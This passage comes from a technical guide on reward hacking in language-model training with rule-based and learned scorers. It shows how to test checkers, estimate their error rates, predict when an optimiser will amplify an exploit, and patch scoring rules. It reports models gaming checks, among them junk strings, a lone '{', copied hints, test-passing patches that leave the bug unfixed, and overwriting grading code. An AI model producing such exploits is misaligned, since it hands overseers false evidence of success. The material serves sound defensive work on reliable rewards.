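Such tests catch only the mistakes a tester has thought of, and the altered sequences may not resemble what agents really do. The checker was therefore also compared with hand labels for 450 real agent runs. It agreed with the labels in 98% of cases, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model that received all the criteria and judged each run by itself agreed in only 72% of cases, and barely half of the runs it accepted were correct.

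An agent still found an exploit when Froger and colleagues used an early version of the checker as a reward. In search tasks, where only the message with the final answer is checked, the agent learned to fill that message with long, nested strings of code that contained no answer. The language model judging the text accepted them. Adding a check on the message's style stopped the exploit.

The paper doesn't say whether the tests came before or after that training, so the episode doesn't prove that the tests missed the exploit. But small alterations of a correct message seem unlikely to have produced pages of nested code. The exploit got past the language model rather than the fixed rules, so a tester should probably spend the most effort on whichever part of a checker leaves the most freedom. In a purely rule-based scorer, that is usually the content of the text.

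A designer can copy the method on a small scale, starting with ten good outputs. For each one, the designer writes a few variants that should still pass and a few that each break exactly one requirement. For example, a code checker should accept the reference solution with its variables renamed, but reject an empty function or the reference solution with one branch deleted.

### False positives and false negatives

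The next step is to estimate how often the scorer is wrong on outputs from the model that will be trained. This requires a labelled sample to measure the share of bad outputs that the scorer accepts (false positives) and the share of good outputs that it rejects (false negatives). A single accuracy figure would combine these two error rates, which affect training differently. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which researchers added random errors to the reward. With the same combined error rate, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

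Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of good outputs that the checker accepts, so the false negative rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good, and it depends on the proportion of good outputs in the sample. Suppose a checker accepts 93% of correct answers and 8% of wrong ones. Among 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, it accepts 837 correct and 8 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. Among 100 correct and 900 wrong answers, the same checker accepts 93 correct and 72 wrong ones, and precision falls to 56%. The outputs of a model at the start of training on hard problems will be closer to the second sample.

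Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of error for maths checkers. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label them. On a separate sample of 1,000 answers, these labels agreed closely with human judgement. Three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more on the answers of the strongest model tested. Their average recall was between 86% and 93%, so they rejected 7% to 14% of the correct answers.

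The checker rejected some correct answers because their notation differed from the key's. When the key gave the number of ways to choose 4 items from n as a combination symbol, the checker rejected the written-out formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. It also rejected 45° when the key had π/4, though the question asked for an angle. Recall was lower for stronger models, apparently because they solved harder problems, which had more complicated answers. On a dataset of general science questions, recall dropped to between 35% and 58%. So false negative rates measured on an easier dataset or a weaker model are likely to be too low.

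Huang and colleagues then tried using language models to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined rewards. They also tested the checking models with junk answers, including a single symbol such as "{".

| Second checker | Precision on answers the rules rejected | Recall on the same answers | Junk symbols accepted | Score on AIME 2024 after training |
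|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules only | – | – | – | 15.3 |
| Small general model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.4 |
| Same model, trained to check answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 17.8 at its best, then a collapse |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 21.7 |

(AIME is a maths competition. The score is the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts.)

Adding the general model as a second check raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 with rules alone to 57.3, which suggests that the false negatives had been limiting the model being trained. Training the small checker made it more accurate on the labelled sample but worse as a reward, so choosing between its two versions by accuracy would have selected the worse one. After about 450 steps, the model learned to exploit the trained checker, which accepted a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. The model's reward rose sharply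 while its real accuracy collapsed. Training with the rules alone produced no such gap between reward and accuracy.

The junk answers were a better but imperfect warning of hacking. The general model accepted almost as many lone symbols as its trained version, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the exploit. xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, rejected nearly all the junk answers, and training with it showed no sign of hacking. It is also twice the size of the other two, so its design may not be the only reason.

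A labelled sample can't rule out rare false positives. If a tester checks 300 wrong answers and the scorer accepts none, its false positive rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). In a training run with a million wrong answers, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 undeserved rewards.

### Searching for exploits

Because a labelled sample provides little information about outputs selected by score, the last test imitates an optimiser and checks what it finds.

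In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used language models as attackers on 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the official fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran every promising patch and compared its behaviour with the official fix's. One exploit changed the security settings only for the exact file names in the test. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8% over three runs, which cost about ten dollars in total. The 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from an earlier version of this audit.

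Not all of these patches are clearly wrong. Sonnet 5.5's patches differed from the official fix on an input described in the bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks. In the other cases, they differed on something the report didn't mention. When Rajan withheld the official fix from the attacker, 31% of the passing "exploits" turned out to be the official fix. A high score found by a hostile search doesn't prove an exploit, so someone still has to judge the quality of the output.

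For a scorer that rates text, the search can be simpler:

1. Submit junk. Try an empty output, a single symbol, a copy of the prompt, the highest-scoring word repeated a hundred times, and a bare list of the keywords or formatting marks that the rules reward. Compare each score with that of a good answer written by a person.
2. Run best-of-n. For each of 50 prompts, draw 600 outputs from the model that will be trained and keep the highest scorer. With 600 draws, there is a 95% chance of catching an exploit that makes up one output in 200 and outscores the rest. Record the best score after 1, 10 and 100 draws as well.
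3. Edit and keep. Start from an ordinary output and make a small random change, such as deleting, repeating or replacing a word, adding punctuation, or pasting in a sentence from another output. Keep the change if the score rises, and undo it if not. Do this a few thousand times from at least 20 starting texts, since a single run may settle on one trick.
4. Have people rate the winners. Mix the top scorers with an equal number of randomly chosen outputs, hide the scores, and ask for ratings of the intended quality. If the scores rise with n and the ratings don't, the extra score is coming from something other than quality.
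5. Sort the bad winners by the rule that let them through, and add an example of each to the known cases.

The test needs two adjustments for a pass-or-fail checker. Many outputs will tie for the top score, so the raters should see a random selection of those that pass. Small edits also rarely turn a fail into a pass, so the edit-and-keep search has no gradual score increases to follow. It works better to start with a good answer that passes and delete pieces for as long as it still passes. With the limit of five uses per word, this would quickly cut an explanation of some code down to one word or nothing.

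### When to stop, and what a pass means

There seems to be no standard rule for ending such a search. One workable rule, with numbers that a designer can adjust, is this:

- If a junk text from step 1 scores as high as a good human answer, stop and repair the scorer.
- After any repair, start again from the paired tests, because a new rule can break an old one.
- Accept the scorer when two full rounds in a row, with new prompts and new starting texts, turn up no new kind of exploit, and the raters grade the winners at least as highly as the random outputs.
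- If the third repair still leaves new exploits, give up on the scorer as a target. It may still be good enough for describing texts.

The designer should fix these numbers before the first round, so that nobody is tempted to stop when it's convenient. Rajan's results show why one round isn't enough. The three runs with Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but together they covered 35, so each run missed at least six.

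A scorer that passes has none of the listed exploits, and a search of a given strength found no others. The gap between Rajan's two attackers shows how much that strength matters. The best-of-n search above examines 30,000 outputs, less than 1% of the number DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced in training. A test report should therefore include the model used for the search and the number of attempts, as well as the result.

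*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows that an audit can miss many faults. The developers checked their training environments (tasks packaged with their checkers) before the run began, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some of the faults, such as empty problem statements, were unrelated to exploits. But one environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left reference solutions where the model could read them. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates again on the model's outputs at the end of training. A designer can also repeat the search on intermediate versions of the model, alongside the usual monitoring of the run.

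## Estimating whether an optimiser will find an exploit and keep it

Designers who search for exploits usually find some, and if they can't fix them all, they need to know which ones matter. An exploit does damage in training only if the model produces it at least occasionally and the optimiser then favours it over honest work. Designers can roughly estimate whether each condition holds, using samples from the starting model and one formula.

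### Nearly every scorer is hackable in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy score that a policy π earns and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

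J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot makes fixed choices. It ignores the kitchen, but cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for leaving one rewarded room uncleaned.

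The second proxy also fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy has the higher proxy score, 1 against 0.9, but it gives the owner only 1 clean room, while the second policy gives an average of 1.9.

The general reason is that a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as a result, on any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help,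 because both sets still leave room for such steps.

Restricting the optimiser to a finite list of policies does help, because there is then nearly always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result to require that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. If they do, a linear reward can only keep the order of the policies, reverse it or make them all equal.

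A language model samples its words from probabilities that training changes in small steps, so the negative result is the one that applies. Practically every rule-based scorer is therefore hackable in this sense, so the label can't distinguish a dangerous scorer from a tolerable one. The definition also counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

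### What a KL penalty does to an exploit

A more useful estimate comes from the policy that training with a KL penalty would ideally reach. For each prompt, such training maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the cost of moving away from it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Written as a sum over all outputs y with scores r(y), the objective is

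Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the result. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every output:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory.

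With a pass-or-fail checker and β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing output by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before dividing by Z. Almost all the probability ends up on outputs that pass. Honest solutions and exploits get the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the starting model solves a task honestly in 20% of its answers and exploits the checker in 2%, the trained model ends up near 91% honest and 9% exploiting. On a harder task, where the starting model still exploits the checker in 2% of its answers but solves the task honestly in only 0.1%, exploits end up at about 95%.

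Graded scores change the ratio. Suppose an exploit scores 0.99, honest work scores 0.60, and the exploit makes up 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's outputs. VADER gives roughly these scores to "great" repeated ten times and to a single "great", respectively. With β = 0.05, the exploit becomes more common relative to honest outputs by a factor of exp((0.99 − 0.60)/0.05), or about 2,440, and its share of all outputs grows to 71%.

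| β | Exploit's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 4.7% |
| 0.07 | 21% |
| 0.05 | 71% |
| 0.03 | 99.8% |

Let h and e be the starting probabilities of honest and exploiting outputs, and Δ the exploit's advantage in score. The exploit overtakes honest work when

Δ/β > ln(h/e)

In the example, Δ/β is 7.8 and ln(h/e) is 6.9. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, ln(h/e) would be 13.8 and the exploit's share would reach only about 0.2%. Choosing β in practice involves a trade-off, since a higher value suppresses the exploit but also holds back real improvement.

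*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for policies whose true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as the model before training. If an exploit is worth nothing, the graded example meets this definition, because honest outputs fall from 99.9% to 29%. The hard task doesn't, even though 95% of the final answers are exploits, because honest answers rise from 0.1% to about 5%. The user of that model may still be worse off, because the checker rejected nearly 98% of its answers before training and now accepts almost all of them, including the exploits.

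### The same exploit under best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling needs a different calculation, the one used earlier for an exploit that makes up one output in 200. If an exploit has a probability of 0.001 per draw and outscores every honest output, the chance of selecting it is 6% with 64 draws and 63% with 1,000.

Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, while the KL-regularised optimum with β = 0.05 multiplied the exploit's weight relative to honest work by about 2,440. Best-of-64 therefore favours the exploit much less here. It also doesn't update the model, so an exploit on one prompt doesn't make exploits on the next prompt more likely. Even so, a service that answers 10,000 requests with best-of-64 would return about 620 exploits.

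If several outputs pass a pass-or-fail checker and the program picks one of them at random, the chance that it picks the exploit depends on the exploit's share of the passing outputs, as it does in training.

### Where sampled training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the scorer stays fixed, that the network can represent any distribution over outputs, and that training reaches the optimum exactly. Real training violates the last two assumptions.

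The formula also leaves out whether training ever samples the exploit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in ten million and every other output fails. With β = 0.05, the formula gives the exploit a final share of 98%. But a training run of 5.3 million answers, the size of R1-Zero's, would have a 41% chance of producing it at least once.

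The same effect favours exploits on hard tasks. If 0.1% of answers solve the task honestly and 2% use an exploit, a group of 16 contains an exploit 28% of the time and an honest solution less than 2% of the time, so most of the early training signal comes from the exploit.

GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so an exploit that scores only slightly higher than honest work is also a bigger risk than the formula implies. In a group with 15 honest answers that each score 0.60, a single exploit gets the same advantage whether it scores 0.61 or 0.99.

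The claim that honest and exploiting outputs keep their ratio is the one most likely to fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent the ideal mixture of passing outputs. It can learn to repeat a single passing output, and when β is small, that policy does almost as well on the training objective, so training tends to collapse onto a few outputs. The argument doesn't predict how large this effect will be. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the pressure to collapse comes from the objective of maximising the average score, which the KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove. Under either mechanism, the surviving outputs could be exploits.

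Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work through a simple example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A model chooses among one correct answer, one exploit and one answer that fails, and training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate without a KL penalty. Whichever passing answer is more common then increases its lead over the other. If the model starts at 20% correct and 2% exploiting, the exploit's share of passing answers falls from 9% to below 1% by the time 99% of answers pass. If it starts at 0.1% correct and 2% exploiting, that share rises from 95% to about 99.9%. Moya and colleagues don't claim that every network behaves this way, but the example suggests that the formula understates how well training can turn out on an easy task and how badly it can turn out on a hard one.

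### When hacking grows

For larger models, Moya and colleagues divide all answers into correct ones (G), hacks that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. For each group, let s be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make its answers more likely, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Under exact gradient training, q grows if and only if

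(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures whether the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative. It increases with q because hacks that already pass contribute to the next update, so hacking can reinforce itself.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a simple model chose among fixed answers with known labels, and two thirds of its choices passed at the start. The first term was −1 and the second was 4q, where q is the share of hacks among the passing answers. With 10% hacks, the two terms summed to −0.6, and both the pass rate and correctness improved throughout. With 30% hacks, the sum was +0.2, and correctness rose and then fell. With 50% hacks, the sum was +1, and correctness fell from the start.

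The share of answers that are correct can rise even when hacks make up more of the passing answers, because the pass rate rises too. If the pass rate goes from 60% to 70% and the share of passing answers that are hacks goes from 30% to 35%, correct answers rise from 42% to 45.5% of all answers. If the share of hacks goes to 45% instead, correct answers fall to 38.5%.

The rejected answers also affect the outcome. When the researchers changed only the features of those answers so that the first term became −3, correctness did not decline in the case with 30% hacks. When the term became +1, correctness declined early. A designer can't easily measure these directions in a large model, so the starting ratio only roughly predicts what will happen.

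### A checker that tests two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. Each prompt gives a table that replaces the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21. The model must apply the table to six digits, so in this example 112122 becomes 121221122121. The checker tests only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are correct but whose first ten are not, so copying the hint is an exploit.

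Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 answers each and no KL penalty. Some runs added a correction based on audits, which give the training algorithm the true label of an accepted answer. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

| Training | Pass the checker (%) | Correct (%) | Hacks (%) |
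|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO, half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

If correct answers and hacks had kept their starting ratio, about 44% of the final answers would have been correct. Only 2.2% were, which is strong evidence that we can't rely on the ratio to hold when hacks start out slightly more common than correct answers. The ratio shifted in the same direction as in the three-answer example.

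The ordinary training data would not have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are hacks. The model samples the same answers, gets the same rewards and makes the same updates in both, so a monitor that uses only this data can't tell them apart. For the same reason, no correction based only on this data can guarantee fewer hacks without putting correct answers at risk. The proof doesn't cover a monitor with outside knowledge of the task, such as a person who can work out the digits.

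The algorithm uses hacks found by audits to estimate which parameter changes make hacks more likely, and it moves the model in the opposite direction. This correction could also make correct answers less likely, so the algorithm first removes the part that would change the overall pass rate. For small steps, the pass rate then stays nearly constant, so a drop in hacks must come with a rise in correct answers.

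The removal mostly saved time, since the final results were similar with and without it. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the removal and 65.6% without it. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

The experiment shows how quickly GRPO can amplify an exploit that is already common. It provides little evidence about whether a model would discover one, because the researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint. The audits were also perfectly accurate, on a task where a program can compute the answer. A designer with such a program would use it as the reward. In a real case, the labels would come from people, who make mistakes, and a rare type of hack might never appear in the audited sample.

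### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

The analysis so far concerns errors that the policy can repeat. Random errors behave differently, and Gupta and Joshi explain why with a short calculation. Let ρ⁺ be the false positive rate and ρ⁻ the false negative rate. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, wrong answers earn ρ⁺ on average and correct ones earn 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

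J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. The signal is weaker than with a perfect checker but still favours correct answers. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

A systematic false positive can give one kind of wrong answer full reward while barely changing J. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the trigger initially occurred and how much better an answer scored when it contained the trigger. The "python" trigger reduced accuracy almost to zero. With a checker that accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy plateaued at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an exact checker. The models didn't exploit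 a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

This distinction makes it reasonable to argue that an imperfect checker can be good enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Without flips, it reached 75.85%. In another study, flipping up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered the score by less than two points. Zhang's study of leaky test suites also supports this for real checker errors, since it found no clear loss of ability.

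There are several reasons not to rely on this too much:

- Tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4.
- The pattern of the noise matters. Flipping 10% of individual answers cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping 15% of whole groups.
- Wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the keys and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them.
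- Some gains may not come from the reward at all. Completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, possibly because it had seen the problems before. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Overall, the evidence supports tolerating errors that a policy can't trigger on purpose, but not a known exploit.

### Capability and sudden onset

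A 2022 paper by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provides early evidence on when reward hacking begins. According to Skalse and colleagues, the paper used hand-built faulty proxy rewards in several environments, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs, the true reward first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Moya and colleagues cite this paper and a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton as evidence that more capable models and stronger optimisation can widen the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

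The results predate the large-scale training of language models on rule-based checkers, but a sudden collapse is unsurprising given the exponential formula. In the graded example, the exploit's share is below 5% at β = 0.10 and reaches 71% at β = 0.05, so testing only at β = 0.10 would have given little warning.

Newer experiments show that the timing can depend on chance and on the exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe training against a language model judge in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers and within about 170 steps. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. Both studies used learned judges, so the step counts may not carry over to fixed rules.

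An exploit can also seem to disappear and then return. When models could overwrite the code that graded them, some early attempts to do so failed, the behaviour became rarer, and later attempts succeeded. This happened most readily when honest reward was scarce.

Capability makes both exploits and honest solutions more likely, so whether a more capable model hacks more depends mostly on the balance between the two. Rajan's newer attacker found far more exploits than the older one, but on the train puzzles GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Earlier training also matters. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking. Two Qwen models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size resisted. An estimate for one model is therefore unreliable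 for another, even with the same scorer.

### A checklist for a known exploit

A designer can work through five questions for each exploit, using samples from the model that will be trained.

1. Can the model reach it? Multiply the exploit's frequency in the samples by the number of answers planned for training. If the product is far below 1, training will probably never produce the exploit. Finding none in 30,000 samples doesn't settle the matter, since the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or about 530 exploits in a run of 5.3 million answers.

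2. Does it score higher than honest work? The right comparison is with the model's typical honest answer, not with the best one a person could write. For a pass-or-fail checker, compare how often each approach passes. A one-word answer may pass a limit on repeated words more reliably than a real explanation does.

3. Is the task hard for this model? Compare the rates of honest and exploiting answers separately for easy and hard prompts. An average of 20% honest answers can hide a group of prompts with 0.1%, where the exploit would dominate.

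4. How strong is the optimisation? For training with a KL penalty, compare Δ/β with ln(h/e). For best-of-n, the chance of selecting the exploit is at most n times its frequency. Without a KL penalty or another limit, even a small advantage can eventually prevail.

5. Can the policy infer or read the rule? Constraint prompts state the rule outright, and an agent may be able to open the test files. A model can also infer a rule from the rewards if the exploit works every time. In these cases the frequency before training is a poor guide, because the model may start to produce the exploit far more often once it has the information.

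An exploit that the model can reach is worth fixing before training if the answer to the second or third question is also yes. If both answers are no, the risk is lower but still worth attention. In Moya and colleagues' simulation with 30% hacks, hacks became more common even though they earned the same reward as correct answers and were initially less common.

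## Repairing the scoring rule

The easiest way to deal with a known exploit is to correct the rule that rewards it. If that isn't enough, a designer can limit how much reward a rule gives, change how several scores combine, or add a learned model that reads the text. Each of these repairs takes more effort than the one before, and none of them prevents every exploit.

### Patching

One extra pair of brackets fixes the misplaced "or" in the code by Hutto and colleagues. This lowers the score of "The food was not remotely so good" from +0.58 to −0.39. The score of "The food was so good" also drops, from +0.58 to +0.49, because it is no longer multiplied by 1.25, a factor meant only for sentences with "never".

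"It was not in any way very good" still scores +0.49 because "not" lies outside the three-word window. Widening the window to the whole sentence lowers its score to −0.39, but also negates praise unrelated to the "not". For example, "We did not wait and the food was good" falls from +0.44 to −0.34.

| Sentence | Real praise? | Window of three words | Window of five words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
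| It was not in any way very good | No | Positive (wrong) | Negative | Negative |
| I wouldn't say, having eaten here twice, that the food was good | No | Positive (wrong) | Positive (wrong) | Negative |
| It was not far and very good | Yes | Positive | Negative (wrong) | Negative (wrong) |
| We did not wait and the food was good | Yes | Positive | Positive | Negative (wrong) |

No window length works for all four sentences. In the second, the negation is ten words before "good", while in the third an unrelated "not" is only four words before it. Narrowing the window to reduce false negatives produces more false positives, and reducing both would require identifying which words the "not" applies to, which can't be done by counting words.

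The wide window removes some false positives, which are usually the more dangerous error when the score is a reward, but it also creates a new one. "We did not wait and the food was horrible" rises from −0.54 to +0.43, so a model could turn any complaint into praise by adding an unrelated "not" to the sentence. The designer can prevent this with a second patch that reverses only positive words and sets negated negative words to 0. The sentence then scores 0, and so does "The food was not horrible", which used to score 0.43. An unrelated "not" can still cancel a complaint, though. Leaving negative words untouched would prevent that too, but "not horrible" would then score −0.54. That may be acceptable when the score is used to reward praise, but probably not when it is used to measure public opinion.

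VADER also uses the same multiplier, −0.74, for every negator. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (2014) tested existing negation rules on sentences with sentiment labels and found that they estimated sentiment poorly. Giving each negator its own effect improved the predictions, so more detailed rules help, at least on ordinary sentences. The best method in the comparison was a neural network that also took account of the negated words.

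False negatives also cause problems in training. With the whole-sentence window, a model scores higher by avoiding "not" in favourable reviews, even when the most natural way to praise the service is "we did not wait".

### Caps and length

Patching the negation rule doesn't stop repetition from inflating the score. VADER limits the credit for exclamation and question marks but not for words. If the scorer counted each lexicon word only once, "great" repeated 125 times would fall from 1.00 to 0.62. CIDEr-D uses a similar cap, set by the reference caption.

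A model can get around this cap with a list of different positive words. Ten words with a valence of 2 each add up to 20 and score 0.98. A cap on the total positive credit would stop that too. If the cap is 5, the maximum score is 0.79. A review that uses "great" and "good" once each already reaches the cap, so further praise does not raise its score.

The score depends on when the code applies the cap. Suppose a review contains two "horrible"s, which total −5, and ten "great"s, which total +31, and the cap is 5. If the code adds everything up and then applies the cap, the review scores 5, and the criticism doesn't lower the score. If the code caps the positive total before adding the negative total, the review scores 0.

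A cap removes the exploit's advantage without penalising the exploit. "Great great" still ties with a sincere review, so which becomes more common depends largely on how often the model produced each before training. The cap also prevents the scorer from distinguishing good reviews from very good ones.

Another way to stop repetition is to divide by length. Alongside its main score, VADER already calculates one such figure, the share of the text that is positive. A positive word counts as its valence plus 1, and a neutral word counts as 1.

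| Text | Positive share |
|---|---|
| The food was great. | 0.577 |
| The food was great. The food was great. | 0.577 |
| Great food | 0.804 |
| Great | 1.000 |

When the score is the share of positive words, repeating a sentence no longer raises it, but deleting neutral words does, so a review of one positive word gets the maximum score of 1. A minimum length wouldn't fix this, because "great" repeated fifty times also scores 1. Length normalisation also needs a cap on repetition, and even then it favours lists of positive adjectives over sentences.

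### Bounded rewards

A designer can also leave the rules alone and transform their output. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations and proposed one they call Preference As Reward (PAR). They worked with learned reward models, whose scores have no fixed upper limit. PAR computes

reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

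Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for a reference answer to the same prompt. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one 6 points higher gets 0.998. The result is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better than the reference.

The formula caps the reward, because very large rewards destabilised training. It also makes the reward rise quickly at first and then level off, because Fu and colleagues found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. In their plain runs, hacking began once the reward model's score passed about 6.

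They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Unlike GRPO, PPO trains a second network to predict rewards. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward | After one pass through the data (%) | Best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 70.5 |
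| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 |

The plain run peaked at about the same level as the PAR run and then collapsed. PAR helps by keeping the model good for longer, which gives the designer more time to stop the run. Fu and colleagues expect hacking to return if training goes on long enough.

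There is little reason to expect PAR to help as much with a rule-based scorer. VADER's final formula already has the recommended shape, with an upper bound and its steepest rise at 0. Even so, both GRPO and best-of-n still favor repeating "great". When Fu and colleagues switched from PPO to GRPO, they saw no reward hacking even without PAR, and PAR improved the later results only slightly.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

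Many rewards combine a rule with an estimate of quality, and the way the two are combined can itself create an exploit. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives half the credit for quality alone and the other half only if the answer also meets the rule.

| Output | Quality | Rule | Average | Product | Quality × (1 + rule) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk that meets the rule | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
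| Fair answer that misses it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Excellent answer that misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair answer that meets it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging the rule and quality scores ranks junk that meets the rule above a fair answer that misses it, and level with an excellent answer that misses it. Multiplying the scores removes this preference, but gives all three answers zero. If a model rarely produces a good answer that also meets the rule, most groups will contain only zeros and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

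When rewards are summed, the total can rise while accuracy falls, and this can happen early in training. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on maths problems with equal weight on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the model switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which raised the total reward from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

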